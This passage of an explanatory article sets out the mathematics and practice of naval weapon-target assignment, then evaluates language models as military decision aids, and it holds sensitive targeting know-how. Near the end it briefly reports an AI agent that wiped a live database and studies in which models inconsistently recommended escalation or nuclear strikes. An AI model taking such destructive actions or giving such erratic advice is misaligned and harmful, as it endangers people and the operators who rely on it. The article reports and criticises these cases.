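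*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel et al., 2026) lists Bayesian networks among the common methods. These work with probabilities instead of points. Suppose one in ten unidentified aircraft is attacking, and attackers are four times as likely as other aircraft to head for the ship and three times as likely to be descending. If these two signs were independent, an aircraft showing both would have odds of (1 × 4 × 3) to 9, or a 57% chance of being an attacker. But the signs are not independent when aircraft are landing nearby. If nearly every aircraft heading for the ship is descending, whether to attack or to land, the descent adds almost no evidence, and the chance is only about 4 in 13, or 31%.

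A network can represent such a link between two signs, whereas a simple sum of points counts the same evidence twice. But engineers must supply a probability for every link, and navies have few recorded attacks from which to estimate these probabilities. The starting figure of one in ten is also a judgement, and may be far too high on a peacetime patrol or far too low at the start of a war.

A model can learn to estimate some of these quantities from examples. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system for combat aircraft. Four kinds of classifier, including neural networks and a decision tree, use short stretches of a target's track to estimate which of eight types it belongs to. Hand-written rules then combine the type with the target's movements to label it hostile, non-hostile or suspicious.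 The system got the type right 88% of the time and the intent right 93% of the time.

Much of the work by Bhutia and colleagues concerns what to do when classifiers disagree. The traditional method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the beliefs that agree and discards the conflict, which can give badly wrong results. If one classifier is 99% sure of a fighter and 1% of an airliner, and another is 99% sure of a missile and 1% of an airliner, the combined result is 100% airliner, because that is the only type both classifiers rated above zero. Bhutia and colleagues instead move the conflicting belief to a set of possible types, so the output shows the uncertainty. If new evidence about intent conflicts too sharply with old evidence, the system stops combining them and starts afresh. This suits an aircraft that turns to attack mid-flight, but one bad measurement might also erase useful history.

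The researchers generated the data behind their accuracy figures because no public dataset exists. Earlier studies of intent also used their own simulated battles, each with its own definition of hostile behaviour, so the results are not directly comparable. A model trained on generated data may recognise the kinds of attack its designers imagined and still misjudge an enemy who attacks differently.

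### The assignment formula

Weapon assignment takes the resulting values and searches for the plan that leaves the least expected damage. The standard problem, which Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out along with several variants, is to choose the plan that minimises

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i is the index for threats and j is the index for weapons. The value of threat i is Vᵢ, which in ship defence is roughly the expected loss if the threat gets through. The probability that weapon j destroys threat i is pᵢⱼ. The decision variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan assigns weapon j to threat i and 0 otherwise. Each weapon can go to at most one threat, so Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every j.

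Each weapon assigned to a threat multiplies the threat's chance of survival by 1 − pᵢⱼ, while a weapon not assigned to it contributes a factor of 1. The product over all weapons is therefore the chance that the threat survives everything fired at it. Multiplying this by Vᵢ gives the expected loss from that threat, and summing over all threats gives the total expected loss.

### A worked example

Suppose three threats, A, B and C, have values of 10, 6 and 2. The ship has four interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying whichever threat it is fired at. If the ship fires none, the expected loss is 18. The table shows how much each successive interceptor reduces that loss.

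| | On A (value 10) | On B (value 6) | On C (value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interceptor | 7.00 | 4.20 | 1.40 |
| Second interceptor | 2.10 | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Third interceptor | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Since the gains shrink down each column, the best plan uses the four largest: 7.00, 4.20, 2.10 and 1.40. The ship fires two interceptors at A and one each at B and C. The expected loss is 10 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.3.

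If threat evaluation wrongly values A at 3, a second interceptor on A appears to save only 0.63, so the plan moves it to B, where it appears to save 1.26. The true expected loss rises to 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 = 4.14, about a quarter more than before. But the software would calculate a loss of only 2.04, because it uses the wrong value for A, and a crew looking at that number would think the new plan was better than the original.

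Small errors in A's value would not change the plan, because the order of the relevant gains stays the same as long as A is worth between 6 and about 22. C's value is much closer to a point where the plan would change. If it drops from 2 to 1.7, the fourth interceptor goes to B and nobody fires at C. An operator who sees a recommended shot disappear might look for a change in the threat, when the cause is a small adjustment to one number.

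If C is a misidentified friend, the optimiser still fires at it, with a 70% chance of shooting it down, because the formula counts destroying any track as a gain and has no term for hitting the wrong one. Engineers can forbid shots at tracks labelled friendly, but that does not help when the label is wrong. They could also add the chance f that C is friendly and a penalty F for destroying a friend, which someone would have to choose. The first shot at C is then worth 0.7 × [(1 − f) × 2 − f × F]. If f is 2% and F is 50, the shot is worth 0.67. A second interceptor on B saves 1.26, so the fourth interceptor goes to B and nobody fires at C. A ship with a fifth interceptor would fire it at C, because a third shot at A saves only 0.63. If f is one third, the shot at C has a negative value, and the optimiser never fires at C, however many interceptors the ship has.

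The hit probabilities can also be wrong, which in this example affects the forecast much more than the choice of plan. If each interceptor has only a 0.4 chance of hitting A, the original plan leaves an expected loss of 6.0, far above the forecast of 3.3. The best plan for the correct probabilities, three interceptors on A and one on B, does only slightly better, at 5.96. The formula also treats every shot as independent. If both interceptors fired at A fail for the same reason, such as a jammer that defeats their seekers, the second adds nothing and the total expected loss is 5.4.

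### Who decides what a threat is worth

The values Vᵢ depend on a judgement about what matters. A navy has to decide how a carrier compares with a tanker, or a damaged warship with a missile that flies on towards a town. To put everything on one scale, it has to weigh lives, ships and the success of the mission against each other. The captain may agree with the result, but other people usually chose the weights and asset priorities months or years earlier. Naeem and colleagues, for example, suggest keeping the weights configurable so that analysts can compare their effects in offline scenarios. Nobody in the operations room has time to reconsider the weights when a missile is 35 seconds away.

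Choosing the formula also involves judgement. Firing all four interceptors is best in the example only because the formula gives interceptors no cost. Norkin gives a version that adds the cost of each weapon used. If an interceptor costs 1.5 on the same scale as the threats, the shot at C, which saves 1.4, is no longer worthwhile. The right cost depends on how many more attacks are expected before the ship can reload, which a price in dollars does not reflect. Another of Norkin's variants requires a minimum chance of destroying particular threats, so that an unacceptable risk is not neglected because it adds little to the total.

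Naeem and colleagues describe a more basic choice between subtractive and preferential defence. The formula above is subtractive, which means it minimises the value of the surviving threats. A preferential defence maximises the value of the surviving assets, and it may abandon one asset to save another. Suppose three missiles are heading for each of two tankers, any one hit would sink a tanker, and the escort again has four interceptors with a 0.7 chance of a hit. The subtractive formula assigns each interceptor to a different missile, so an average of 3.2 missiles get through. If two of the targeted missiles come from each group, both tankers are certain to sink, because one missile in each group faces no defence.

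Using all four interceptors to defend one tanker gives it a 0.91 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 45% chance of survival. An average of about 3.7 missiles get through, which is more than before, and the other tanker has no protection, but the escort may save one ship. A navy might have good reasons to choose either formula. Naeem and colleagues warn that the subtractive strategy fails when many threats attack each asset, while the preferential one is very sensitive to uncertain data. In this example, the escort would need to know which missiles were heading for which tanker. The software can leave a ship undefended within milliseconds, but a person has to have approved that policy beforehand.

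### Why the general problem is hard

In the worked example, the interceptors were identical, and picking the largest gain each time was enough. This method can fail when the weapons differ. Suppose threat A has a value of 10 and threat B a value of 9. Weapon 1 has a 0.9 chance of stopping A and a 0.8 chance of stopping B, while weapon 2 has a 0.8 chance against A and a 0.1 chance against B. Firing weapon 1 at A gives the largest single gain, but it leaves weapon 2 for B, where it will probably miss, and the expected loss is 9.1. Swapping the weapons reduces the expected loss to 3.8. Naeem and colleagues criticise many existing systems for assigning weapons one target at a time in this way.

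Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete in its yes-or-no version, which asks whether any plan has an expected loss below a given number. A computer can easily check a proposed plan by evaluating the formula, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades. No known algorithm guarantees the best plan in every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

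A blog post, *Weapon-target assignment problem*, gives a shorter proof than the original. Its main idea can be shown with two threats of equal value and four weapons, which leave either threat with a survival chance of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6 respectively. The survival chances multiply when weapons are fired at the same threat, so firing the first and last at one threat and the middle two at the other leaves each with a 1/12 chance of survival. This is the best plan, because for a fixed overall product the sum of two survival chances is smallest when they are equal. Finding the plan therefore means splitting 2, 3, 4 and 6 into two groups with equal products. The full proof adds two weapons that turn this into the question of whether some of a set of numbers multiply to a given target, which mathematicians already knew to be NP-complete.

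The result describes the worst case, and some restricted cases are much easier. Norkin notes that dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller problems, can solve the version with identical weapons. In *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), Nithyanand, Toohill and Johnson found that if the number of threats is fixed, an algorithm can get as close to the best answer as desired, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of weapons and the precision required.

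### Exact and greedy solvers

Exact solvers have improved greatly. According to *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, published in 2007, no earlier exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. The best methods now work with patterns, each a complete set of weapons for one threat. The solver starts with a few patterns and temporarily allows fractions of them. The solution gives each weapon a value, which the solver uses to look for new patterns that would lower the expected loss. When it can find no more, it rules out the fractions by splitting the problem into branches.

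Pytlak and colleagues timed one such method on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor.

| Weapons | Threats | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.004 seconds |
| 40 | 20 | 0.009 seconds |
| 400 | 400 | 0.54 seconds |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 41 seconds |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | 1,169 seconds |

The last two rows show that solving time does not depend on size alone, since problems with more weapons than threats are harder. But a warship under attack needs to match at most dozens of weapons to dozens of threats, which an exact solver can do in a few hundredths of a second. NP-completeness is therefore a poor argument for using a learned solver on a single ship, at least for the basic problem. Real systems add constraints on firing arcs, guidance channels and timing, which Pytlak and colleagues find easier to include in a slightly slower version of their method.

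Greedy methods are still useful. The best known, maximum marginal return, repeatedly assigns whichever weapon reduces the expected loss the most. It is fast and easy to explain, but it can fail in the way described above. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) calls exact methods impractical for large real-world problems, but the timings by Pytlak and colleagues contradict this for the basic version of the problem. The paper's argument for a greedy method is stronger when several ships or aircraft must coordinate without a central computer, because sending every ship's weapon data to one place takes time, the central ship may be lost, and radio transmissions can reveal a ship's position.

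In this method, each ship holds data on its own weapons, and all ships share a list of threats and their values. Each ship calculates how much its best available shot would reduce the total loss and broadcasts that number as a bid. If two bids conflict, the ships settle which one wins. Bids on different threats affect separate terms of the total loss, so the ships can accept them all at once. In simulations, the method produced a lower expected loss and required less communication than two earlier methods. One of those two could not assign several weapons to the same threat. In the worked example, that restriction alone would raise the expected loss from 3.3 to 5.4.

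Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that when all threats are identical and all weapons are identical, no plan for a single salvo beats spreading the interceptors as evenly as possible. An operator can work out this plan by hand and could use it as a quick check on a more complicated recommendation.

### Shooting, looking and shooting again

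The basic formula assumes that the ship fires everything at once. If there is time, a ship can save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only if necessary. Two interceptors that each have a 70% chance of destroying a target give a 91% chance overall either way, but checking after the first reduces the average number used from 2 to 1.3.

Pytlak and colleagues simulated three rounds with 400 weapons and 400 threats, solving the assignment problem again after each round. The expected value of the surviving threats was about 1,300, compared with about 2,460 for a single salvo. With 20 weapons against 80 threats, using several rounds had no clear benefit because the defender ran out of weapons either way. The simulation favored the defender because the solver received a correct report of which threats had survived and no new ones appeared after the first round. Random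 arrivals were nevertheless the stated reason for studying the dynamic problem. The benefit also depends on having time for a second round, which a ship with 35 seconds of warning may not have.

Working out the best policy for several rounds in advance is much harder than solving one round. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* whether simple rules would do instead. In their model, the defender has a fixed number of shots per round and learns the results after each round. Spreading the shots evenly over the surviving threats is optimal when all threats are equally hard to hit. If the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the number of extra rounds an even spread needs to clear the attack stays below a fixed limit, however large the attack. Greedy rules that account for each threat's difficulty came close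 to the optimum in numerical tests. Chen and colleagues recommend the even spread when nobody knows how hard the threats are to hit, as might happen with a new type of missile.

They also found that the best rule depends on the goal. A defender may want to clear the attack quickly, destroy every threat before a deadline or avoid wasting shots on threats that are already dead. If one hit would sink the ship, destroying every threat before the deadline makes the most sense. In the worked example, the chance of destroying all three threats with four interceptors is 45%, whichever threat gets two. The threats' values of 10, 6 and 2 no longer matter, because missing any threat is a complete failure. The crew therefore needs to know which goal the software is designed to meet, as well as the plan it recommends.

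### Learned solvers

In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to increase its reward. This is attractive for weapon assignment because the program can learn to plan ahead under conditions that are hard to write into a formula, such as noisy sensors, guns that need time to turn and threats that arrive one after another. Training may take hours or days, but a small trained network then produces an assignment almost instantly.

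Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, used reinforcement learning to train a program to defend three zones against 50 drones. The defender had four weapons, each of which had to turn towards its target and recharge for half a second after firing. The program received imprecise data on the drones' positions and sometimes incorrect data on the size of their explosive charges. Its penalty for each hit was the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone. After 80 million training steps, it faced 500 simulated attacks. Average damage was 40.7% of the maximum, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule. The program also kept its weapons pointed at targets for longer than the rule did.

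This is an improvement of about 22%, but the hand-written rule was a weak baseline. It scored each drone by its explosive power and its distance from all three zones, weighted by each zone's value and size. It ignored speed and course, so it could not estimate time to impact, whereas the learned program received several successive positions for every drone and could infer its motion. Palmas mentions a better kind of rule, which estimates the expected loss from the distance to impact and the value of the zone, but compared the program only with the weaker rule and a random policy. The study also does not compare it with an exact solver that recalculates its plan as the attack unfolds. The study shows that the program learned something useful, but gives no reason to prefer it to the methods described above.

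The attacks were also limited in that the drones followed preset paths without reacting to the defence, and the whole battle took place in an area 200 metres across. An enemy who learned which drones the program tends to leave until last could send the largest charges along the routes those drones take. Palmas intends the program to support a human operator's decisions, and lists decoys, coordinated group attacks and field trials as future work.

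A learned solver can also have human judgements about value built into it during training. Palmas gave the three zones values of 2, 5 and 10 and kept them the same in every simulated attack. These values affected the penalties during training, but the program does not receive them as inputs. If people took shelter in the least valuable zone and a commander decided it now mattered most, an operator could not simply enter a new value. Engineers would have to retrain the program unless they had trained it with many different values from the start. With an exact solver, an operator can change Vᵢ and get a new plan in milliseconds, and an inspector can read the old value and ask who chose it.

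Other learned approaches are less developed. Pytlak and colleagues cite an earlier form of reinforcement learning that took several hours to solve problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 threats, though this is weak evidence about current methods. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a large language model to the dynamic problem. A language model may be more useful for explaining a plan than for calculating it, since exact solvers already do the calculation quickly and reliably.

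### The Royal Navy's trials in 2021

Two decision aids for ranking threats and assigning weapons ran on the British destroyer *Dragon* and frigate *Lancaster* in May 2021. The ships were taking part in Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off the Scottish coast with more than 15 ships from ten nations. The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) led the work on the aids.

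STARTLE, made by the British company Roke, monitored the air picture and gave operators live recommendations and alerts. SYCOIEA (System Coordinating Integrated Effect Assignment), made by the IT company CGI, then evaluated threats and recommended a weapon or other countermeasure against them. *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* (Scott, 2021) reports that SYCOIEA could work for a single ship or a whole force. Both programs used computing infrastructure and an open combat management system from BAE Systems, so they could run alongside the ships' existing software.

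The government announced the trial in a press release titled *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) makes the narrower claim that earlier experiments with AI had not involved live missiles. The Royal Navy said SYCOIEA let teams identify incoming missiles and choose a weapon faster than "even the most experienced operator". A leading seaman on *Lancaster* said he had identified threats more quickly than usual and could "even outwit the operations room".

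These accounts contain no measurements, such as the number of attacks, the reaction times with and without the software, the rate of false alarms or how often experts agreed with the recommended weapon. They also omit which parts of the two programs used machine learning and which used rules or optimisation. Speed is an advantage only if the answer is right, and the software is more likely to be right in a missile-defence exercise, where the crew expects an attack. The trial would therefore have been a weak test of whether the software could tell a missile from an airliner on an ordinary day. It may have been a good test of whether the software worked with real radar data and ship's equipment, but the navy published no results on that either.

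According to Scott, Dstl also wanted live data to refine the programs. The public accounts were written around the time of the exercise and give no date for entry into service, so it is unclear from them whether either program was permanently installed on a British warship.

Dstl continued to study the same tasks in its Intelligent Ship project, in which several software agents worked with human operators in a simulated operations room. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, a 2024 paper by Tate and Cooke, reviews the project. CGI led the second and third phases and Roke also took part, though it is unclear whether they reused the 2021 software. Threat evaluation and weapon assignment offered opportunities for complex interaction between several agents and operators. Agents could recommend conflicting actions, so the team developed another agent, based on reinforcement learning, to choose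 between the recommendations. The team later considered rules, optimisation and Bayesian methods for the same job.

The agent that chooses between two plans also needs a measure of which is better, which adds to the problem of values. Tate and Cooke stress that the agent's choices must be explainable, and they expect rules or human intervention to remain sufficient for many tasks, at lower cost. Their experiments did not use realistic data, so they had a limited understanding of how data quality would affect the system and its users.

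## Language models as assistants to the command team

The programs described so far take in measurements and produce a label, a score or a plan. A command team also works with text, such as orders, rules of engagement, intelligence reports and watch logs. Language models can process this text. Developers train them to predict the next word in huge amounts of writing, then train them further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model connected to other programs, such as a database search or a simulation, which it can run in sequence to complete a task.

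Armed forces want language models to summarise the situation, answer questions about orders and manuals, draft options for a commander and operate other software. Most published claims concern headquarters software, and much less is public about language models in a ship's CMS.

### In headquarters

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 with three of its regional commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the software does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision. But commanders can choose only among the options the software presents, unless someone has time to look for others.

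Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, the main company behind the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven's image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box, and a user can select one and compare the available ways to strike it. These tasks do not need a language model. Neither Maven nor the Pentagon's general chatbot portal is a ship's CMS. The portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

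Thales lists language models among the technologies in three of its products. MINDS drafts reports for image analysts in 10 minutes instead of 30. HexaForce produces situation reports and translates orders between the message formats of allied systems. ANTICIPE recommends courses of action, and Thales wants it to cut a 24-hour decision cycle to minutes. In a NATO exercise in October 2023, ten people using ANTICIPE acted as a shadow headquarters alongside a real one with 1,000 staff, but Thales doesn't say how the two compared. The company also offers ANTICIPE for SkyView, its air defence command system.

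Airbus has defined about 90 specialised agents for a similar system. A commander would type a task in ordinary language, and the agents would determine which of them are needed and show the result on a map. One agent picks out relevant images and reports. Another can send a drone or satellite to collect more information, so the system can do more than give advice.

### On ships

The Turkish company Havelsan has described the most concrete plan for a language model in a ship's CMS. In August 2025, it was connecting its MAIN assistant to ADVENT, a CMS used in nine countries, according to ASDNews' *Havelsan Integrates National Artificial Intelligence Into ADVENT Combat Management System* (2025). At first, MAIN is to find maintenance instructions and answer questions about the system. Havelsan had finished laboratory tests and planned for MAIN to later give commanders real-time recommendations.

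Havelsan presented a wider set of functions called ADVENT-AI in May 2026. Naval News' *HAVELSAN Unveils ADVENT-AI Combat Management System at SAHA 2026* (2026) lists a voice assistant, detection of unusual tracks, help with the tactical picture and predictions of how effective gunfire will be. Existing ships could get these through software updates. The article doesn't specify which of them use a language model, and most could work without one.

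Other navies are further behind or have published less. Hanwha's language-model interface is still a prototype. In France, about fifteen Naval Group employees have joined Thales' AI unit and are studying uses such as tactical-picture modules for command centres. Naval Group's *cortAIx* names the language-model developer Mistral AI as a partner. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes an agent that suggests a new course, speed or depth when a ship or submarine detects a threat. None of these sources gives an error rate for a shipboard assistant.

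### Hours for planning, seconds for an engagement

Planning is the easier case because staff have time to check the output. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests using AI to shorten the 72-hour cycle in which American planners schedule daily air sorties. If a model drafts part of that schedule in a minute, people could spend an hour looking for mistakes and still save time.

During an engagement, an officer has little time even to read a language model's answer. Reading 100 words at four words a second takes 25 seconds, and a fast missile may arrive 35 seconds after it appears at the radar horizon. Thales seems to keep language models out of this role in its own products. It is developing missile-defence software that coordinates sensors and weapons in under a second, and it lists the technologies as optimisation algorithms and distributed decision-making rather than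 language models.

Some researchers want a language model in the engagement itself. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, from the German Aerospace Center, proposes one that assigns in-flight interceptors to targets. At set intervals, the software puts the positions, speeds and priorities into a prompt, and the model returns a list of pairings. A conventional guidance law then steers each interceptor until the next update. The researchers report more consistent assignments, but they tested the idea only in simulation. They also assume a central coordinator with complete information on the state of every interceptor, target and defended asset, which the crew of *Gettysburg* certainly did not have.

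### One query, step by step

Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, describes in detail how an assistant called MATE answers pilots' questions from air combat manuals. MATE works without an internet connection, as an assistant on a ship would have to, but it is not part of a CMS.

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the manuals into passages of 1,200 characters, each overlapping the next by 250. It converts each passage into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
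2. The pilot types a question. The software converts it in the same way and finds the five passages whose numbers are most similar.
3. It joins these passages together, most similar first, and cuts the result off at 4,000 characters.
4. It sends the model the passages, the question and a standing instruction to answer concisely, rely strictly on the text and say when a question falls outside it.
5. The model writes an answer, which appears in a window as it is generated.

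This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The main check on the content is the instruction in step 4, which the model may fail to follow. Dantas does not describe a separate program that compares the finished answer with the passages.

The cutoff in step 3 can remove text that changes the answer. Five passages contain 6,000 characters, so the model receives three in full, a third of the fourth and none of the fifth. Suppose an officer on a ship asks whether the crew may fire on an aircraft that ignores radio warnings. The first passage permits this under certain conditions, and the fifth makes an exception for aircraft on civil routes. The model could correctly summarise everything it received and still give a dangerously wrong answer.

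Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated MATE's answers to five questions with each of three models. The average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5. One question, about the weaknesses of a formation, got exactly 3 from every pilot for every model, and Dantas suspects the search had supplied the wrong passages. A larger model would probably write better answers, but it would have the same problem if the search missed the relevant text. The test was very small, and the pilots rated how adequate the answers were instead of counting errors.

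### How this differs from an optimiser

An engineer who reruns a weapon-assignment optimiser with the same inputs gets the same plan or one that scores equally well. A language model has no stated objective such as expected loss, and its answers are normally partly random. It gives each possible next word or word fragment a score z, turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature, and draws one. Between two candidates whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.25. Engineers can remove most of the randomness by setting T close to zero, but rewording the question still changes the scores.

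*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' answers to questions about nuclear policy vary between runs. Each question was put to eight models five times at temperature 1, with the options shuffled each time. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A user who asks only once would not see this variation. Even a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time.

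The German proposal shows the other difference. A conventional method might score each pairing of interceptor and target as

c = w₁ × distance + w₂ × relative speed + w₃ × threat level + w₄ × importance to the mission

and choose the pairings with the lowest total. The researchers object, reasonably, that the weights are brittle and have to be tuned for each scenario. Their model gets the same information without weights. But it still has to trade distance against threat level somehow, and the trade is as hidden as in the learned solvers.

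A safer arrangement would use the language model only to pass requests to an optimiser. If an officer types "protect the tanker first", the model could raise the tanker's value and run the optimiser. The model might raise the wrong value, so the display should show the change before the optimiser runs. The officer could then check one number, which is much easier than checking a paragraph of reasoning.

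### Comparing language models with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 experts from academia, intelligence, government and the armed forces. The experts formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which a carrier strike group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they recommended a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training varied. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. The teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

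GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game as the experts, 80 times each. In each game, the model wrote a discussion among six advisers and then their decisions. For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is fairly weak evidence of agreement, because a study with only 48 human teams could easily miss moderate differences.

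On the other actions, all three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Experts who began with de-escalatory actions turned aggressive in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

The effect of instructions is more worrying for a military user. Adding to the briefing that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the strike group and avoid escalation made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more, but they became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any model. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues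 call a "farcical harmony".

These models are now old, and the researchers asked them to imitate a team rather than give advice. The closest comparison with newer models is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and choices as groups of business students in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Since each choice had three to six options, random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

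The comparison has problems that weaken it as evidence against the models. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the models, under the published prompt, answer both rounds in one reply. This difference alone might explain much of the drop. The students were also not security experts, and the study does not measure how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

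Newer models remain sensitive to how a question is framed. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in the same scenarios. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. The study had no human comparison, so it is unknown whether experts would have changed their answers less.

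Deadlines may have a large effect on a language model's advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had models lead opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation score rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. A government in a nuclear crisis faces very different choices from a ship under missile attack, so these scores can't be used to predict what a shipboard assistant would recommend. But every engagement has a deadline, and a navy should test whether its assistant gives different advice when time is short.

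### Benefits, faults and safeguards

The best argument for these assistants is that people in an operations room don't have time to read everything that matters. On *Gettysburg*, the log recorded repeated IFF failures, but the watch that took over did not know about them. A language model could have searched the log before the handover and put the failures at the top of a one-page summary. This task can take several minutes, and the outgoing watch could check the result.

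Most of the evidence on time saved comes from companies with a commercial interest. *Media Monitor* (2026), an item promoting an e-book by the contractor Scale AI, cites tests in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster and produced work at least as good as that of control groups. It doesn't name the organisation that ran the tests. MATE's pilots gave it full marks for speed compared with searching the manual by hand.

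Models can also suggest options that a tired staff has missed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they can generate ideas without human bias or emotion. The claim about bias is too optimistic, because a model's recommendations depend heavily on which country it is advising. Solopova and colleagues also found that all six models mostly justified their choices by stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned like an adversary. A commander who asks several models may therefore get a longer list of options that still omits the one the enemy would choose.

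Omissions are probably the most dangerous fault, since a reader can't see what is missing. If the handover summary on *Gettysburg* had left out the IFF failures, the new watch would have had one more reason to trust the equipment. Dantas plans to improve how MATE divides manuals, selects passages and passes them to the model. For a short set of rules of engagement, a navy could avoid the search by giving the model the whole document. The model might still leave something out of its answer, so testers should include questions whose correct answer depends on an exception.

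Invented details are easier to catch. Retrieval helps because it gives the model real text to work from, though *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) warns that models may still make overconfident errors and unsupported interpretations. Airbus says its framework aims to prevent invented answers and make results traceable, but doesn't explain how. In a CMS, ordinary software could compare every track number, speed and label in an answer with the track database and block any that did not match. This would not catch a false claim about an aircraft's intent, because the database holds no correct answer to compare it with.

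Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports a more general objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it writes, so Sikka argues that it will inevitably make things up when a task needs more. This is a good reason to leave weapon assignment to a solver, but a weaker objection to an assistant that can run the solver, or to one that only has to find a paragraph in a manual.

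Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. The pilots gave MATE 4.3 for clarity but 3.7 for the relevance of the text it had found. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, could make this worse. Showing the source passage beside the answer would help if the officer has time to read it. Some designers might add a second model to argue against the first, but judging by the simulated advisers in the wargame, the two could agree instead. Newer models may argue better, though two trained on similar data can still make the same mistake.

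To address sensitivity to phrasing, a navy could replace free typing with a fixed set of tested questions. The US Army is trying another approach with COA-GPT, which drafts plans for staff officers. Leaders can show what they want by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Software can also submit the same question several times and show the user any differences between the answers. But a model can repeat a wrong answer. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

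Agents need further limits because their mistakes can become actions. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One about a company whose agent wiped a live database. The Brazilian proposal allows its agent to suggest and rank options but not carry out attacks. A navy would also have to restrict less obvious actions, such as changing a track's label, because a weapon may later fire based on that label. Such limits could be hard to enforce if many offices build their own agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

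## Who may fire: engagement modes and rules set in advance

A wrong label on a track does the most damage when a weapon fires on that track, and the engagement mode determines how many people have to act before that can happen. In some modes the weapon fires only if a person approves (human in the loop), while in others it fires unless a person stops it (human on the loop). Navies rarely discuss their settings, but enough is public about three American systems (Aegis, the Patriot batteries and the Phalanx gun) to compare them.

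### From manual to automatic

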